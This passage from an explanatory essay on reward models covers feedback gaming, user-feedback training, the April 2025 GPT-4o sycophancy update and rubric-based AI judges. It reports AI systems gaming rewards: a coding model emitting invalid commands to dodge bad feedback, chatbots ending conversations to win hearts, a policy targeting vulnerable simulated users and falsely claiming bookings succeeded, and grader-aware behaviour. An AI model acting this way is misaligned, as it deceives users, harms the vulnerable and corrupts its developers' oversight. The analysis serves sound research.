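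With each round, the proxy's scores came closer to the fixed model's. The first-round policy's gold score collapsed to below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high KL divergence. Some overoptimization remained under every setup.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. New ratings help by narrowing the gap between the proxy's scores and the rater model's, and after those rounds the gap was smaller. Each new proxy had also learned only from answers written by earlier policies, so its scores diverged from the rater model's again once the new policy wrote answers unlike those. They diverged fastest in the first round.

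The amount of data probably also matters. If the best attainable score grows as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues found for a single round, then going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises the score by 4.9 per cent, and going from 3,000 to 4,000 by only 1.8 per cent. The formula doesn't account for later comparisons coming from better policies, which should make them more informative.

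Training each proxy reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging the proxies from different rounds did little better than using the latest one, though combining helped more with larger proxies. Restarting the policy from the original model was safest, but it limits how much the policy can gain from continued training. Policies that continued from their predecessors could not recover from early overoptimization, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

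These results concern only divergence between the rater and the reward model. The fixed model would have rated an answer the same in round four as in round one, but a person might not. With human raters, keeping the old comparisons might have a further benefit, because some of those comparisons would date from before the policy had influenced anyone.

Wolf and colleagues also discuss whether repeated retraining converges. A reward model is "performatively stable" if optimising a policy against it, collecting new ratings and retraining produces the same reward model. They cannot guarantee rapid convergence to a stable reward model, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. With human raters, a stable reward model might also be one that perfectly predicts the ratings of people whom the policy has already influenced.

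### Training on what users do

Users supply far more feedback than paid raters, and they do it for free, but most never rate anything and none follow the developer's rating instructions. Users also come back, so a chatbot has repeated chances to influence the same person.

Companies were training on user feedback by 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a dataset of 50 million partial conversations from the chatbot app Chai, with records of what users did next, such as how many more messages they sent and whether they asked for a different reply. The developers trained a reward model on this data and used it for best-of-n with live users, generating several candidate replies and sending the one that scored highest.

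*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in 1,000 gets one. The researchers chose hearts because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

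| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger increase is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, with a margin of error of about nine. The smaller increase is much less certain and could be anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent.

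The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, so its prediction was not the main problem. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, because people tend to leave one as a conversation ends. A policy can learn to write goodbyes more easily than it can learn to hold conversations worth a heart. In one example, a trained version answered a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day and ending the conversation. The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is gaming, although the test doesn't show how many of the extra hearts came from goodbyes and how many from the more cheerful tone.

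Han and colleagues also suggest using the reward model to help decide which versions to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Developers would then be selecting versions partly by predicted approval, even if none of the versions had trained on it. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. None of the ten had been directly optimised for hearts, so the correlation may not hold for versions that are.

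Other companies retrain much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, turns users' responses to its coding model Composer into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. With such short cycles, the model learns from its own recent answers rather than those of an outdated version, which lowers the risk of overoptimization. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.3 per cent, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.1 per cent.

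The team also found two reward hacks. In the first, Composer exploited a rule about the commands it issues to act on a user's files. The developers had at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid command, and Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the bad reward. This is close to feedback tampering, since the model's action kept bad feedback out of the training data, much as the agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid world avoided the user's correction. But Composer could have learned this without planning it. Training made ordinary failures less likely and did not penalize invalid commands, so invalid commands could make up a growing share of its attempts.

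In the second case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, since people who need working code will complain, and each hack then serves as a bug report. This is a good argument for code, which either runs or doesn't. It is weaker when users can't see the fault, and weaker still when the fault is something they enjoy.

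### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot trained on user feedback learns to harm users. They had language models play all the users, because deliberately running such a test on real people would be hard to justify. The policy they trained was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already gone through safety training, and it talked to the simulated users in four settings.

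| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A user who tried something risky and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers and nudge the user towards it |
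| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the policy on these examples without a reward model, so it learned directly from the approval of the people it talked to. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

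At first, harmful answers could get good feedback from every simulated user, which is unrealistic for therapy. Later runs therefore included users who gave good feedback only for sound advice. Even when 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful support, the policy learned to give it to those users while treating the others properly.

Even a group this small can matter if the policy can identify its members. Suppose a harmful answer gains 1 point with the 2 per cent and loses 1 point with everyone else. If the policy treated all users alike, harmful answers would lose 0.96 points on average, and training would discourage them. If it can tell the users apart, it gains a point each time it gives a harmful answer to someone in the small group. This can work even with imperfect signs of who belongs to the group. If a sign appears in 90 per cent of the small group and 1 per cent of the others, 65 per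 cent of the users who show it belong to the small group, so giving them harmful answers still gains points on average.

In the main experiment, the policy could read a profile that described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, it also learned to use an arbitrary sign, targeting users whose profiles mentioned red things rather than blue ones. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the two groups, it learned to probe users during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully with 75 per cent of the vulnerable users and 20 per cent of the others.

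Paid raters are harder to target this way. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who judge their own conversations with the model are an exception, because their messages give the model information about them.

One of the two kinds of remedy the researchers tried was mixing standard safety data into the training examples. This barely reduced the harm in therapy, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the examples. It also improved the model's scores on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made a harmful model look safer. A model that had learned to target the 2 per cent scored about the same on these tests as it had before training.

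The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the policy from claiming success, but the policy learned instead to raise doubts about the trip. The second model often missed this, even though it could see the failed bookings and had been told that hiding an error counts as deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the second model removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

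All the users were simulated, so the experiments show what a policy can learn from such feedback but not how many people give it. The set-up was also artificial in that the booking tool always failed and risky choices led to happier users. Most conversations had only one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm.

Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in a user's preferences. Their simulated users kept the same instructions throughout, so they could not come to like flattery more over time. The false reports of successful bookings come closer to input tampering because they misled the user about what had happened.

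### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that one user jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, and the chatbot told them the plan had potential. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

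In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

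The two accounts differ slightly about the ratings. In the first, OpenAI was already using them to shape its models, while in the second, the reward based on them was an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

Adding a new reward signal can weaken an existing one, even if the new signal is usually right. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 1.5 points higher on predicted thumbs-up. If the main signal gets 90 per cent of the weight and predicted thumbs-up gets the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.75 points lower overall. At 60 per cent the two answers tie, and at 50 per cent the flattering answer scores 0.25 points higher. These numbers are invented because OpenAI gave no weights in either account.

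OpenAI's usual tests did not stop the release. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a *Times* investigation. The company had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to flatter and to prolong conversations, and three employees said the team had set up a chat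 channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly said that the last couple of updates, which included the restored one, had been too sycophantic. According to the *Times*, the company did not want to go back further because doing so would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

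OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small changes. In its first account, it had said it would change how it used feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Later disclosures

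In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. That month it released GPT-5, which flattered users less. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and circulated a memo setting a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A company that stops training on thumbs-up ratings can therefore still favour versions that users like, if it chooses between versions by how many people return.

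Averages from A/B tests can also hide harm to a small group. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a version harmed only these people, its average ratings would hardly change. The estimate doesn't mean that any version had learned to target them, as Williams and colleagues' policy did with its vulnerable users.

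A habit can also build up across model versions while people's preferences stay the same, as in the second row of the table of repeated rounds. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. The reward had favoured metaphors with such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread to responses without it. OpenAI reused some of the models' answers as training examples, and found many mentions of goblins in those for GPT-5.5. It had removed the reward by then, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

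### Whether GPT-4o tampered with its feedback

The case for tampering rests on what happened before the April update. The March version was already sycophantic, and people had been using it for weeks. If its flattery made them like flattery more, their thumbs-up ratings and their choices in the A/B test would have carried that influence into the next version. The A/B test could also have rewarded a candidate for its effect on people during the test. Tampering was therefore possible, but nothing OpenAI or the *Times* reported shows that users' tastes had changed. People liked flattery before ChatGPT existed, so a reward based on their ratings would have favoured it anyway.

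The argument for calling the update gaming is that it scored well while going against OpenAI's written principles for its models, which discouraged sycophancy. The combined reward was faulty, and the policy did what that reward favoured instead of what the company intended. This meets the definition used for the other examples here, which doesn't require the policy to have understood the fault or searched for it.

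One could also reasonably say that the policy faithfully served short-term approval. Users in the A/B test preferred the new version, and more of them came back each day. Many people seem to have enjoyed the answers themselves, whereas in a typical case of gaming, such as the goodbyes in Meta's chatbot, the policy exploits a gap between the signal and what people enjoy. The objection is that other users hated the update within days of its release, so approval in the test did not predict approval in general, or even the approval of the same people after a week.

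The best explanation of the known facts is that the model faithfully served users' short-term approval. This is compatible with gaming, since a policy can give users what they like in the moment and still fail to do what its developer intended. Tampering remains possible but unproven. To test for it, OpenAI could have shown the same pairs of answers to heavy users of the sycophantic March version and to similar people who had not used it, ideally with use assigned at random. If the heavy users had chosen flattery more often, that would have shown that the model had changed the people whose approval trained its successor.

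## AI judges and written rubrics in place of human raters

Developers now take part of the reward from other language models, written criteria, or programs that check an answer. The score then predicts something other than a human rater's approval, and sometimes it doesn't predict anyone's approval. If no people do the rating, a language model can't influence the people who train its successor.

### What developers have disclosed

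DeepSeek has made the clearest break with human comparisons. Its R1 model still relied partly on reward models for general preferences. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later family of models, describes training without the usual kind of reward model. Rules or test cases score the tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the policy itself judges the answers using written scoring criteria, known as rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains it both to write answers and to evaluate them. DeepSeek reports that this made the scores robust and required only a small set of human annotations.

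DeepSeek trained specialists for different fields in this way. It then trained the released model to imitate more than ten of them, replacing a round of reinforcement learning used for the previous version. The released model can therefore pick up habits that the judge rewarded in a specialist, even though no judge scores answers during this imitation stage.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose less. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes that post-training aimed to bring the model's behaviour into line with its constitution, a written statement of values. The company also hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection", so people still choose between answers, but its description of training doesn't identify what supplied the reward. The workers' choices might train a reward model or only help to test the policy. *Behold Mythos!*, an article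 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later card, covers its account of training under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary". OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits research in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description general enough that it could apply to almost any modern model.

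Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reward for these closed models comes from human comparisons. DeepSeek's account shows only that developers can train a capable model with few of them.

### What the substitutes predict

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaced human raters with a language model for judging harmlessness. The language model compared pairs of answers against written principles, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness. On harmlessness, the reward model therefore predicted which answer the language model would choose under those principles.

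A rubric grader scores a single answer against a list of criteria. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, a language model gives each criterion a mark from 0 to 4. Dividing by 4 gives s, a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average weighted by each criterion's importance w:

R(y) = Σ w · s(y) / Σ w

This estimates how far the answer meets requirements that somebody wrote down, whether or not any rater would like the result.

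A judge model writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, and what it predicts depends on how its developers trained it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a smaller judge trained to match the median mark that several leading models gave sample answers on each criterion of a rubric. That judge predicts the opinion of a panel of other models. Its training rewarded only the parts of its output that a program could check, not the written reasoning, so the reasoning may not be what produced the mark.

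An automatic check, such as a unit test that compares a program's output with the correct one, doesn't predict anyone's approval. Because no rater is involved, there is no judgment to influence or predict badly. The only remaining gap is between passing the check and true quality.

### One wrong answer under three scores

In the earlier example, a user asks whether 2100 will be a leap year. One answer is a friendly but wrong yes with an explanation, and the other is a curt but correct no that cites the rule that century years must be divisible by 400. If raters pick the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, a fitted reward model scores it 0.41 higher, but that difference doesn't show why they preferred it.

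Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 5 to stating that 2100 is not a leap year, 3 to giving the rule for century years and 2 to having a friendly tone, with each criterion marked out of 4. The wrong answer gets marks of 0, 0 and 4, so it scores 2/10, or 0.2. The correct answer gets 4, 4 and 2, so it scores (5 + 3 + 1)/10, or 0.9.

The rubric works because its author knew the answer. A general-purpose rubric might instead give points for a direct reply, a reason and a friendly tone, with the same weights. The wrong answer would then get full marks, while the correct one would still score 0.9. The last column of the table assumes that the policy starts wrong 30 per cent of the time and trains with a KL penalty of weight 0.1.

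| Source of the score | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to raters | 0.41 | 0 | 96% |
| Rubric that states the fact | 0.2 | 0.9 | Under 0.1% |
| General rubric | 1.0 | 0.9 | 54% |

A grader with knowledge of the calendar rule might give no credit for a false reason, but the score would then depend more on that knowledge than on the rubric. Even when the general rubric fails, a developer can read it and notice that it doesn't require answers to be true, whereas finding the same fault in a reward model takes experiments on its scores.

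### Who writes the criteria

Training can require a separate rubric for each of thousands of prompts, so language models often write them. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a model from the DeepSeek-V4 family reads a question and seven answers ranked from best to worst, then writes three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5. The criteria stay fixed throughout training. The answers and their rankings come from Nectar, a public dataset that GPT-4 ranked, so no human rater takes part.

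This procedure can turn a bias in the ranking into a written criterion. If the ranking favours long answers, a model asked to explain it may well write a criterion about thoroughness, which sounds reasonable but rewards length.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers image generation, adds a separate check that applies each new rubric to the original pair. The researchers revise or discard any rubric that doesn't recover the original preference. They describe this as a weak safeguard against self-reinforcing errors. A rubric that accurately reproduces a bad preference still passes the check.

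Human comparisons can also train the model that writes the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), this model earns a reward when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. It also loses reward for bad formatting and gains some when a judge model rates the rubric highly. Only the first signal comes from people. Raters' choices still affect the final score, though through one more step than in ordinary RLHF. If those raters liked confident reports, training can reward rubrics that favor confidence.

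A critique contains more information than a choice alone, because it may reveal whether the rater chose for accuracy or tone. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a model to derive criteria from human critiques and then to supply criteria for examples that have none. Judges trained with these criteria improved on all seven reward-model benchmarks tested, with both base models, so human critiques can still improve judges built from recent language models. However, the benchmarks measure how well a judge picks the better answer from a fixed set, not how reliable it remains once a policy trains against it.

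### Results from training on rubrics

Better rubrics can produce a better policy. *Rubricon* (2026) trained the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with identical settings, using automatically generated rubrics from a different method each time. The model trained on Rubricon's rubrics, which were refined over two rounds, scored higher at every checkpoint on unseen questions from HealthBench, a health benchmark.

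Experts wrote the rubrics for the test, which makes the result stronger evidence than a rising training score. But the same Gemini model applied the rubrics in training and in the test. If the policy had learned phrasing that this grader scores too highly, its test score would also have risen. The experiment also compared one set of machine-written rubrics with another, so it doesn't show whether either would beat human ratings.

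*Autorubric* (2026) describes a smaller training run that used expert-curated criteria. The dataset had 402 prompts with detailed instructions and about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four-fifths of the prompts. Its average score on those prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. Of ten checkpoints, the one from halfway through the run scored best on the remaining prompts.

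The training score fell, whereas in overoptimization it rises, which suggests unstable training more than a policy exploiting a flaw in the grader. Answers also did not get steadily longer, as they might have if the grader rewarded length. But the run had only 50 steps, too few to show what a policy would learn to exploit under heavier optimization.

The run does show why developers like such graders. The grader scored 12,800 answers, eight for each of 32 prompts at each of 50 steps, and cost about 12 dollars. A human rater spending one minute per answer would have needed more than 210 hours.

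### Judges with tastes of their own

Judge models have biases that no rater gave them directly. Earlier studies cited in *Reward Engine* (2026) found that their verdicts depend on an answer's position and presentation, even when its content is the same. *Reward Engine* treats the evaluator like software, testing the reward on counterexamples before use, re-running all the old cases after each repair, and freezing the result while it is in use. This should stop known faults from coming back, though a policy may still find new ones.

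Judges might also favour their own work, and Anthropic tested for this when it assessed Claude Mythos 5. This bias need not distort training, even when the policy is its own judge. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, compares each answer's score only with the scores of other answers the policy wrote to the same prompt. If the judge adds the same bonus to all of them, the bonus cancels, as a uniform offset does in decoupled approval. A larger bonus for answers more typical of the policy's style would not cancel, and training would make that style more common. The bias is more harmful when a judge compares a model's answer with a person's, for instance to decide which examples to keep for later training.

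Shared mistakes are a more serious problem when a policy judges itself. If the network has learned that every fourth year is a leap year, it will say that 2100 is a leap year and then approve that answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. DeepSeek trains the judging as well as the answering, which could correct such errors, but only where a human annotation or a good rubric exposes them.

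A frozen judge at least stays the same while the policy changes. When the judge and the policy share weights, every update to the policy may also change the standard by which it is scored. The causal argument for predicted approval relied on a fixed evaluator, which this design lacks. This isn't tampering in the sense of a policy seeking influence over its reward, because the developer designed the system this way.

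### What automatic checks leave out

Writing style and flattery don't affect the result of a unit test. But Wang and colleagues point out that such checks are narrow, because they reward the final answer regardless of how the policy reached it. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it comes from sound reasoning, invented reasoning or a guess. For example, if the question is whether 2100 is a leap year, a program that checks only for "no" would accept the reply "No, because 2100 is an odd number."

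Checks also can't cover most of what people want from a long piece of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. The leading models averaged 65 per cent in an earlier round of the project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, where Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave some reasons why models can do better on benchmarks than on real work. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Benchmarks test finished models, but a reward made of similar checks would also leave out work that is hard to grade.

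When a check rewards the wrong thing, the source of the error is easier to identify. Shapira and colleagues call a biased check a failure of specification, since a correct one would distinguish good outcomes from bad. A developer can quickly rewrite a faulty check. A bias in a fitted reward model instead reflects the preferences of the people who supplied the ratings, which the developer can't change.

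A policy can still learn about whatever replaces human raters. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5's internal activity for signs that it was aware of a grader. This awareness increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled deployment. It was also more common in some kinds of coding environment than in others, and suppressing it changed how the model communicated in those environments. A model can be aware of a grader without cheating, but if it behaves differently when it expects a grade, its grades are a less reliable guide to how it behaves otherwise.

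### Written rules or real raters

Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to a failure to model them. They take this as support for using feedback from explicit rules or other models, which need not copy raters' biases. The argument is persuasive where a rule can specify the correct answer. For example, a criterion that rewards correcting the user's mistake about 2100 gives the correct answer a higher score, and raters' taste for agreement can affect that score only if it influenced whoever wrote the criterion.

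Most criteria are less definite. If a rubric asks for an answer that is "helpful" or "appropriately warm", the judge has to rely on what it learned from text and its own training about what people find helpful or warm. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting target as a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. If developers trained the judge on human preferences, it may favor agreement because human raters did. Small open models that were already sycophantic after imitating larger models' answers may have acquired the tendency in a similar way.

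Developers also have more trouble telling when a judge model is wrong about what people want. They can test a fitted reward model against the raters whose choices it predicts, as InstructGPT's developers did. But a judge model that rates one answer as more helpful isn't predicting any particular person's choice. If raters disagree with it, they may have been careless, or the judge may be wrong. A developer could find out which by collecting careful ratings of many such cases, but that would bring back the expense that using a judge had saved.
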